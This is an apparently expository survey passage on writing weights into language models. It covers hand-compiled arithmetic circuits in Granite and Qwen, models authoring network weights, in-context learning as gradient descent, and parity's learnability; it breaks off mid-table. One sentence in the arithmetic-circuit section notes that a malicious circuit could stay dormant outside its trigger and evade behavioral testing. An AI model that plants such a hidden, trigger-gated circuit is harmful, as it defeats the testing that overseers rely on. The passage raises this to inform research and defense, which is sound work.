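AdderBoard networks can only add. In November 2026, Sah placed arithmetic circuits inside two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, by calculating the weights without any training. The circuits add, subtract and multiply signed numbers of up to six digits, but products can have at most seven digits.

The main obstacle is normalization. Both models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A circuit that stores $x$ therefore receives $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ depends on everything else in the residual stream and varies more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. The feed-forward sublayers also have no constant terms, so they cannot use a fixed threshold such as the 1/4 in the rounding gadget. A coordinate that always holds 1 could replace the constant, but normalization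 turns it into $\lambda$ as well.

Compiled networks such as Tracr's avoid the problem by having no normalization. Sah's remedy is to recover the ratio of two stored numbers, since both have been multiplied by the same $\lambda$. Next to $x$, the circuit stores a reference $r$, usually 1. It then uses a row of hidden units whose gate weights are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each unit multiplies two quantities, one of them passed through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined by $\mathrm{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$. Their sum is

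$$\frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}\big(-e^{k\Delta}\lambda r\big)\,\big(-e^{k\Delta}\lambda x\big) \;\approx\; \frac{x}{r}, \qquad \Delta = 0.55 .$$

Substituting $t = e^{k\Delta}\lambda r$ shows why $\lambda$ disappears. Each term becomes $x/r$ times $t^2/(1+e^t)$, which is large only when $t$ is around 2. Multiplying $\lambda$ by three moves this peak two units along the row without changing its shape. The table gives the share of $x/r$ that each unit contributes.

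| Unit $k$ | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.302 | 0.285 | 0.099 | 0.007 |
| $\lambda = 3$ | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.302 | 0.285 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both rows add up to 1 when the small contributions from units further left are included, so a stored 7 comes out as 7 in either case. With an unlimited row of units, the error from the spacing is below 0.001 percent. A finite row works as long as the bump stays inside it.

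A carry also needs a yes-or-no decision, which takes two layers. The first computes a quantity $p$ that is large when $x$ exceeds the threshold and almost zero otherwise. The second divides $p$ by itself with the same row of units. The result is 1 if $p$ is large and practically 0 if $p$ is tiny, because the bump then lies beyond the end of the row. When Sah replaced the row with gates at a single scale, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 96.7 to 8.3 percent for Granite and from 99.7 to 20.0 percent for Qwen.

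The circuit sends a number and its reference together between positions, so the receiving position can take their ratio. It uses attention heads for this in Granite and the short convolutions inside the linear-type layers in Qwen, where it leaves the eight full-attention layers unchanged.

### The added width and the results

Sah places the circuits in new coordinates, adding 1,140 to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen, both of which were originally 2,560 wide. The original weights cannot read the new coordinates, and the arithmetic circuit does not write to the old ones. They interact only through RMSNorm, which now averages over more entries. Multiplying the original normalization weights by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$, where $d$ is the old width and $K$ the added width, corrects for this. Without the correction, accuracy on a set of science questions fell by about 19 percentage points for Granite and 54 for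 Qwen.

Reusing existing coordinates doesn't work, since the pretrained models already use every direction of the residual stream. Sah cleared the least important directions in Granite and put the circuit there. Arithmetic still worked, but perplexity rose from 14.3 to 1,743, and the model could no longer predict text.

Only 1.33 million of the new weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen are nonzero, but the wider networks have about twice as many parameters as the originals when stored as ordinary full matrices. Sah avoids most of this increase by running the nonzero part as a separate sparse module.

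On 1,200 unseen problems, the circuit's output digits were correct 99.17 percent of the time in Granite and 100 percent in Qwen. Running the circuit in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised Granite to 100 percent. The complete answers were less accurate because the language model resumes generating text after the last digit. Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits, so only 90.75 percent of its answers passed a strict check, compared with 99.50 percent for Qwen.

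Sah compares the circuits with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. On a different test, where the circuits scored 96.7 and 99.7 percent, Granite reached 42.2 percent and Qwen 61.7 percent after LoRA training on 12,800 examples. The untouched Qwen model scored 73.7 percent, so fine-tuning made it worse. This suggests that the fine-tuning, which ran for only 400 steps, was a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show how well a more careful training run would do.

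Ordinary language ability stayed almost the same. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the change.

| Test | Granite before | Granite after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.16 | 74.15 | 75.59 | 76.35 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 75.17 | 75.26 | 92.49 | 92.41 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 27.70 | 27.60 | 42.80 | 42.60 |
| Five tests combined | 56.47 | 56.92 | 66.14 | 66.37 |

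A circuit can compute correctly and still harm the model if its output is in an unfamiliar format. An earlier version of the circuit wrote one digit per token, but Granite's vocabulary has tokens for groups of up to three digits. The model had not been trained on numbers split this way and misread them. Its accuracy on 60 GSM8K problems dropped from 68.3 to 36.7 percent, although the circuit's arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong. Having the circuit write the usual three-digit groups fixed this.

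The circuits activate only for certain formats, which exclude decimals, numbers with commas and longer chains of operations. None of 11,134 texts outside their range activated them, and when inactive they add exactly zero. Sah warns that a malicious circuit could hide in the same way, because behavioral tests would miss it unless they happened to include its trigger.

### Networks that language models write

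Language models have begun to set weights by reasoning about them. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks without running the networks. GPT-6 Astra also edited 0.016 percent of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

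*'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra wrote Python programs to work on Qwen. Astra's edit mainly stopped Qwen from repeating itself endlessly, so it is weak evidence that Qwen became better at mathematics. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks, leading models could write working control networks but could not yet repair language models.

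Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game experiments within days. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and no attention. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), Astra's networks for a miniature version of Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, the first two close to the original 517. Takehi and colleagues had compared their network with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which scored 25. That baseline was probably poor, since other researchers have reported about 679 for well-tuned PPO on the same game, though perhaps with different scoring.

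Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks to play a mirrored and an upside-down version of Breakout. These networks had an average score of 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra had not simply memorized a Breakout network.

They also asked models to write the same strategies as ordinary Python code. The code did better in every case.

| Model | Game | Python program | Written network |
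|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | about 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | about 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 | below 5 |

Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. Their internal structure also resembles that of a program. The Breakout network has 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486 and uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Four of those six units predict where the ball will land. Two models independently translated the network back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

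Recognizing handwritten digits is different because no short program does it well. Astra's networks, written without access to the images, averaged 49.6 percent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0 percent, and a trained network with the same layout reaches 96.7 percent. Language models seem to write good weights mainly when they can already state an algorithm for the task.

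Transformers show a similar pattern. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked language models to put scientific knowledge into various architectures, using only ten example questions. On a test of multiple-choice questions with four options, a two-layer transformer written by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36.1 percent. A keyword search through the same facts, stored as a list of plain sentences, scored higher. Fifteen larger architectures, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, averaged 43.1 percent.

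When Opus could choose its own design, it built a sparse table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure. This design scored 50.8 percent at first and 54.4 percent after several rounds of revision. A two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 3,358 questions scored 29.8 percent, while a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same questions scored 82.1 percent.

Hand-set weights may also be hard to improve by training. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote networks for unpublished games from a description of the rules, and a single PPO update removed most of one network's success.

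### One language model inside another

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small model to write children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into Qwen3.5-0.8B. The larger model handles the conversation and passes requests for stories to the smaller one.

To make exact compilation possible, they restricted the story model during training. Qwen computes in bfloat16, which represents every whole number only from −256 to 256. Each hidden unit of the story model therefore outputs 0 or 1, depending on whether a sum $z$ of whole numbers reaches a threshold $\theta$. Two ReLU units compute this without error:

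$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta).$$

The possible values of $z$ span at most 511, so at least one of two mirrored versions of this formula stays within the exact range. The compiled model matched a separate whole-number implementation in every 300-character test run.

An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a processor into the larger Qwen3.5-4B and ran a different story model on it as a program, somewhat as Percepta's interpreter runs compiled C. This method uses about 25,000 host-model tokens for each character of the story, compared with one token when the story model is compiled directly.

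The direct approach predicts text less well. Its story model has about 20 times as many weights as the one in QwenPU, but needs 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for QwenPU's. The restrictions on its arithmetic may be responsible, but Chawla and Dhiman did not test them separately.

The conversation model gives the same replies as before to 15 of 16 test prompts. But the combined file takes up 18.1 gigabytes, whereas 0.8 billion parameters in bfloat16 need about 1.6 gigabytes. A separate small model could run on the same machine, and Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that it might need fewer resources.

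## Where trained weights resemble a construction

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, provides the best-known case in which training seems to reproduce a construction. In the construction, one linear attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

### One gradient step in one layer

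Suppose the prompt holds $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, and that an unknown linear rule $y = Wx$ produced the examples. Gradient descent starts from a guess $W_0$ and shifts it to reduce the average squared error. A step of size $\eta$ changes the guess by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

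The second formula already has the form of linear attention. Each example contributes a value, its current error, multiplied by a raw score, the inner product of two inputs. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, therefore put each example in one token $(x_i, y_i)$ and set

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

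Queries and keys copy the input, and the value matrix computes the error. The layer adds $-\Delta W x_j$ to the label slot of every token. The query token's label slot starts at $-W_0x_q$ and ends at the negative of the new prediction, so the network flips the sign when it reads out the answer.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0, a step size of 0.1 and the query 3.

| Example | Score | Value | Product |
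|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by 0.1/2 gives −1.5, and flipping the sign gives a prediction of 1.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction. The average gradient is −5, so the weight moves from 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The true rule, $y = 2x$, gives 6, so one step moves the prediction a quarter of the way from 0 to 6.

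The layer also changes the labels of the two examples, from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. These are the errors that remain after the step, so a second copy of the layer can carry on from them. It brings the prediction to 2.625, as a second gradient step would. (The keys and values must leave out the query token. In the first layer its value is zero anyway, but from the second layer on it would count as an extra, wrong example.)

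### Comparing trained layers with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten inputs each, drawing a new random rule for every prompt. They compared its predictions with those of the constructed layer, set to its best step size, on 10,000 new tasks. They also compared the two layers' sensitivities, meaning how each prediction changed with the query. For a linear layer, these sensitivities fully describe the rule fitted to the examples. The two layers' sensitivities had almost the same direction and size.

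A trained layer could match gradient descent on familiar tasks while using a different algorithm, so von Oswald and colleagues also tested unfamiliar ones. In the example above, doubling every input, including the query, multiplies the prediction of a gradient step by four, while an exact least-squares fit still predicts 6. When they rescaled the inputs, the trained layer's loss rose along with that of gradient descent. Both also diverged when applied repeatedly, and both improved steadily for 50 rounds once the researchers scaled each update by 0.75.

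The trained weights also matched the constructed ones. Only the products $W_OW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ affect the output, and doubling one while halving the other leaves it unchanged. After correcting for this rescaling, averaging the trained and constructed weights did not change the loss. The match required enough variety in the training tasks. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, whereas layers trained on more than 2,048 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

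### Why one layer settles on a gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. In their setting, the inputs and the weights of the hidden linear rule are Gaussian with no preferred direction, and the labels contain noise. The best predictor is ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs. A linear attention layer outputs a polynomial of low degree, so it can only approximate this predictor. Because rotating the data doesn't change its distribution, the best approximation treats all directions alike, and only the step size $\eta$ is left to choose. Every weight setting with the lowest possible loss therefore outputs $\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$ for a query $x_q$, which is the prediction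 after one gradient step from zero.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimum becomes a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derive the factor for a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, given $n$ examples:

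$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With ten examples and two directions of variance 4 and 1, the factors are about 0.20 and 0.63. As the number of examples grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The sum in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training can reach the optimum for one linear attention layer. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, arrives there from a suitable random start. The trained layer is brittle because its preconditioner suits only the input distribution it was trained on. The large nonlinear transformers in the paper's experiments performed better on new input distributions, so they probably do something more flexible than a fixed gradient step.

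The one-layer match is less impressive than it may seem, because the architecture determines the algorithm here much more than the task does. Mahankali and colleagues also used random neural networks to produce the labels, and the optimum was still a gradient step for *linear* regression. A single linear layer can do little else that is useful with such prompts, while a larger network has many alternatives.

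### What changes with more layers

With more layers, trained networks generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent they call GD++ described these networks well. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input $x_j$ by $(I - \gamma XX^{\top})x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. This changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^{\top}$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 3 and 0.3 become about 1.47 and 0.28, so their ratio drops from 10 to about 5. The smaller ratio speeds up gradient descent, which is slow when some eigenvalues are much larger than others.

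The evidence weakens with depth. When the same layer was applied twice, the trained and constructed weights could still be averaged without hurting performance. With five separate layers, matching the outputs required a step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, and simply averaging the weights no longer worked for most random seeds.

The theoretical results also weaken as layers are added. Ahn and colleagues characterize the optimum for two layers only under restrictions on the weights. For deeper networks, they show that preconditioned gradient descent corresponds to critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it, and there can be several of these. When they trained three-layer networks, they found the predicted matrices, with a loss near zero. But in the first of these experiments they held most matrix entries at zero, and every network of that form performs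 some kind of preconditioned gradient descent. The experiment could therefore show which preconditioner training produced, but not whether training would lead to another family of algorithms.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that trained transformers are closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. Newton's method estimates the inverse of $S = XX^{\top}$ by repeating $M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$. For the two examples above, $S$ is 5. Starting from $M = 0.1$, three rounds give 0.1992, close to the true inverse of 0.2, and a fitted slope of 1.99. Three gradient steps give a slope of 1.16.

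In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the predictions of successive layers tracked successive Newton iterations, with about three iterations per middle layer. Their construction needs roughly one layer per iteration, so the trained network can't be implementing it exactly. It converges at a similar rate by some method that needs fewer layers. GD++ and Newton's method may also be more similar than their names suggest, since von Oswald and colleagues compare the GD++ correction to a heavily truncated series for the matrix inverse that Newton's method approximates.

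### Do pretrained language models do this?

All these networks were trained only on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models train on ordinary text, where in-context learning emerges without being the objective. Even if some weights perform gradient descent and specialized training can find them, training on text may not.

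They also object that the factor $\eta/N$ depends on the number of examples, and that nothing explains how a model would adjust it. This is a problem for linear attention, where twice as many examples produce roughly twice the step. They calculate that at the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This second argument is weak, because rotating the residual stream fills in the zeros without changing the function the model computes.

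A better test would use a property that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the matrices. Zhang and colleagues do cite one observation that suggests a resemblance. In some leading vision transformers, the products $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ and $W_OW_V$ are close to multiples of the identity. This is compatible with constructions of this kind, but far from proof that the models use one.

The argument from example order is stronger. Batch gradient descent averages over its examples, so their order can't matter, but shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answer. In tests on LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues found in-context learning more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, both of which also depend on order. A causal mask explains part of this. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), adding a causal mask turns the construction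 into online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks. This method processes examples one at a time, so its result depends on their order, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. Order sensitivity therefore rules out batch gradient descent for masked models, but it doesn't rule out online gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The two procedures favored different tokens. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512, and only the latter was comparable to in-context learning. This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the construction, whose gradient steps act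 on a small implicit model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried using the value matrix of a single layer to represent that model, but they acknowledge that they could not test every possibility.

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that the construction also differs from practice in using linear attention and tokens that hold an input together with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues had partial answers to both. For small scores $e^s \approx 1 + s$, so subtracting one softmax head from another cancels the unwanted constant, and the weights of a trained two-head layer showed this cancellation. The layer still matched gradient descent less closely than linear attention did. When inputs and labels came in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to first copy each label next to its input and then take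 one gradient step.

Theory has since moved toward softmax attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) covers classification by kernel gradient descent, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers networks with several layers. Both use architectures closer to those used in practice, but neither settles what a model learns from training on text. *Learning without training* (2025) still lists implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis, while *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the one-layer construction and warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practice. That warning seems right for language models, although there is strong evidence that small networks trained on regression use some gradient-like method.

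### Sparse token selection

The convergence proof for regression covers linear attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proves that training finds constructed weights in a softmax attention layer. In the task it studies, the input is $T$ tokens and a list of $q$ positions, and the correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions.

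The construction gives each position a code and turns the list into a query vector. The inner product of this vector with a position's code is 1 if the position is on the list and about 0 otherwise. If the combined key-query matrix is $C$ times the identity on the position codes, each listed position gets the attention weight

$$\frac{1}{q + (T-q)e^{-C}}.$$

For 200 tokens and three listed positions, this weight is 0.005 at $C = 0$, about 0.23 at $C = 5$, and 0.332 at $C = 10$, where it is close to the ideal of one third. The value matrix copies the tokens' content but not their codes.

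In the theorem, the tokens are independent standard Gaussian vectors, every list of $q$ positions is equally likely, and all weights start at zero. The proof then needs these simplifications:

- The network has one layer and one head, and the query token attends only to the other tokens.
- A single matrix replaces the separate key and query matrices. With two matrices that both start at zero, neither would ever receive a gradient.
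- Gradient descent uses the exact average loss over all possible data, so the theorem doesn't say how many training examples are enough.
- The position codes are random and nearly orthogonal, and the model's output is an average over many draws of them.

Because of the symmetry in this setting, the key-query matrix is some number $C$ times the identity on the position codes throughout training, and the value matrix is some number $\alpha$ times the identity on the contents. All other entries stay at zero. The theory therefore describes the 31,500 weights in the main experiment with only two numbers. In the simpler case of one-hot codes, $\alpha$ quickly approaches 1, while $C$ keeps growing because softmax reaches exact thirds only in the limit. The loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

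The weights still converged to the predicted pattern when Wang and colleagues trained the layer on random batches of 256 examples, and when they started a smaller model from random weights. For the main experiment, the theorem guarantees a loss of 0.01 only after roughly 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, but about 10,000 were enough in practice. Models trained on inputs of 200 tokens with freshly drawn codes also worked on inputs of 400, but with fixed codes the error on longer inputs never reached zero.

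### What makes a match convincing

Matching outputs are the weakest evidence that trained weights resemble a construction, and they are most informative on inputs where rival algorithms give different answers. Doubling the inputs distinguishes a gradient step from least squares, but doubling the labels doesn't, because it doubles both predictions. Even when outputs match perfectly, the weights can be very different, both for bracket languages and for majority.

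Internal quantities that match a construction's narrow the possible explanations of how a trained network computes its output. If the two-layer regression network follows the construction, its label slots should hold the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3, after the first layer. A researcher could look for them with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The attention patterns of the $k$-hop models have the same limitation as evidence.

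An intervention tests whether the network uses the quantity, and the construction predicts both the direction and size of the effect. If an experimenter changes the first remaining error from 1.5 to 0 before the second layer, the prediction should fall from 2.625 to 2.4. A network that solves the task another way would be unlikely to give that number. Averaging trained and constructed weights, or running a trained layer 50 times, tests similar predictions on the whole layer at once.

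In larger models, the usual intervention is activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ways this can mislead. The copied state may not fit its new context, correlated variables may move together, or a second circuit may produce the same behavior. The book recommends patching in unrelated states as controls and testing on new families of prompts.

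*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a direction found by a probe from the model's hidden states and uses random directions as a control. It then passes the altered states straight to the output head without running the later layers on them. The test can show that the output head relies on that direction, but not that the rest of the network computes with it.

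## Where training misses weights that exist

Small networks trained on regression prompts end up close to a known construction. For many other tasks, suitable weights exist but training does not reach them. The standard example is parity, which Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network computes at every length but trained transformers learn poorly or not at all.

How poorly transformers learn parity depends on the training setup. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that models trained on short strings did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained five four-layer models on 65,536 examples of eight bits each. The models got only 49.7 to 59.1 percent of a sample of their own training data right, even though there are just 256 different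 eight-bit strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trained networks without a causal mask, each on strings of a single length, and some runs fitted parity on strings of up to 30 bits. Training can therefore find parity at a fixed, moderate length, and a theory has to explain why this gets harder as strings grow.

### Why parity solutions are fragile

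Hahn and Rofin's explanation starts from sensitivity, the number of bits in a string whose flip would change the answer. A function's average sensitivity is this number averaged over all strings. In a majority vote of three bits, six of the eight strings split two to one, and flipping either of the two majority bits changes the answer, so the average is 1.5. Every flip changes the parity of a string, so parity's average is 3. At 101 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 8 and parity has 101.

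Because a single bit has little influence on a softmax average over $n$ positions, a sensitive network needs large weights or a layer normalization that magnifies tiny differences. Hahn and Rofin prove a trade-off between the two:

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n} .$$

Here $C$ grows with the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads, and $B(x)$ is the product over all layers of 1 plus the largest magnification in that layer. For parity the right-hand side grows almost like $\sqrt n$, so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. The right-hand side doesn't grow for majority or for returning the first bit.

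Strong magnification makes a network sensitive to small errors in its weights. Suppose one layer encodes "odd" as $(0.001, -0.001)$ and "even" as $(-0.001, 0.001)$, which normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ enlarges to $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. If an error in a bias adds 0.01 to the first coordinate, the vectors become $(0.011, -0.001)$ and $(0.009, 0.001)$. Normalization turns both into $(1, -1)$, so the network can no longer distinguish odd from even. In Chiang and Cholak's network, the signal shrinks as the string gets longer, so smaller weight errors are enough to destroy it.

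A second theorem shows that every transformer for parity has this problem, if its width is more than 12 times its depth. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in a random direction, leaving the position codes alone, and let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the mean squared change in the output over all strings of length $n$. If the outputs are $+1$ and $-1$, then

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty}\, S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} \;-\; (\text{a term exponentially small in the width}).$$

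For parity the bound is close to 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority the bound is no higher than zero, so it is uninformative. However small the change to the weights, it will cause errors on long enough strings, but at any given length there may still be a region of usable weights around the solution. This fits the experiments, where training sometimes works at one length but the resulting network fails on longer strings.

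Hahn and Rofin trained networks on parity, majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, and kept only runs that fitted the function. They measured sharpness, which is how much random changes to the weights altered the output. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. When they trained on parity at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

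The theorem describes the loss surface but not the path that training takes across it, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail. It also covers only networks without a causal mask. Kövér and colleagues found that under four common ways of choosing random initial weights, the networks' sensitivities were heavily skewed toward zero. The skew persisted after training, and networks trained on parity never reached the sensitivities that parity requires.

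A function with low sensitivity can still be hard to learn. The parity of a few fixed bits has the same low sensitivity no matter how many other bits are in the input. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers can learn it, but with 64 or more input bits, at most one training run in 25 succeeded at each length.

### The logic paradox

Training on parity often fails to fit the data at all. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a task where training fits the data almost perfectly but still does not find the constructed solution.

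Each problem lists facts and rules in simple English and asks whether a statement follows. For example, if Alice is kind and brave, kind and brave people are calm, and calm people are wise, then Alice is wise. This problem has depth 2 because it takes two steps of reasoning. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and their depths range from 0 to 6.

Zhang and colleagues first wrote weights for BERT, a 12-layer language model. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions the model has already established. The last layer also passes the answer to the first token. These weights solve every problem up to depth 10.

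They then trained BERT on 560,000 examples, drawn in one of two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The "labels first" method assigns truth values to the statements, then picks rules consistent with those values. Both methods can produce every problem in the space, and both use the same rules of logic. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

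| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

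A model that had learned the constructed algorithm would score the same in every row. The trained models had instead picked up statistical cues. A statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules, so the number of rules alone helps predict the answer. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent with 80 rules.

To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original data did worse on the balanced problems, with accuracy at depth 6 falling from 95.5 to 88.3 percent. Training on balanced data raised accuracy on labels-first problems of depth 6 from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. The cue therefore explained part of the gap, but most of the gap remained after balancing.

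The number of samples needed grows quickly as more cues are removed at once. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature are true, balancing true and false problems leaves only a share $2(1-p)$ of them. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are true, so a balanced set needs about 5.5 times as many samples. Fixing the average rule length and the number of rules as well raises the share of true problems to 99.1 percent and the factor to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is infeasible. Their estimate applies to removing cues by discarding examples, and it leaves open whether a different training signal would help.

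### ALTA and training on a program's steps

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for testing one such signal. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. It follows Tracr but uses the same weights in every layer, so a program can contain a loop, and the number of layers can depend on the input.

As in RASP, an ALTA program has variables with one value per position and attention heads that look them up. ALTA adds a list of rules for how the variables change. The compiler gives each rule one hidden unit, which switches on when all the rule's conditions hold, whereas Tracr needs a unit for every combination of values. An ALTA program for SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

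Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for parity. Two of them pass a running parity from left to right, one position per layer. Each position starts with its own bit and a flag that marks whether its value is final. If the left neighbor's value is final, the position combines that value with its own bit and marks the result as final. The string 101 becomes 111 after one layer and 110 after two, and the 0 in the last position means the string has an even number of ones. These two programs differ only in whether they find the neighbor by absolute or relative position. The third program counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd.

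All three compiled networks are exact. To see which could be learned, Shaw and colleagues ran each program on strings of up to 20 bits and recorded every variable before and after every sublayer. They trained the feed-forward weights to reproduce each recorded step and tested the networks on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They also trained ordinary transformers on only the final answers.

| Training signal | Result on strings of 21 to 40 bits |
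|---|---|
| Steps of the sequential program, relative positions | correct at all lengths |
| Steps of the sequential program, absolute positions | fails, because the new positions never appeared in training |
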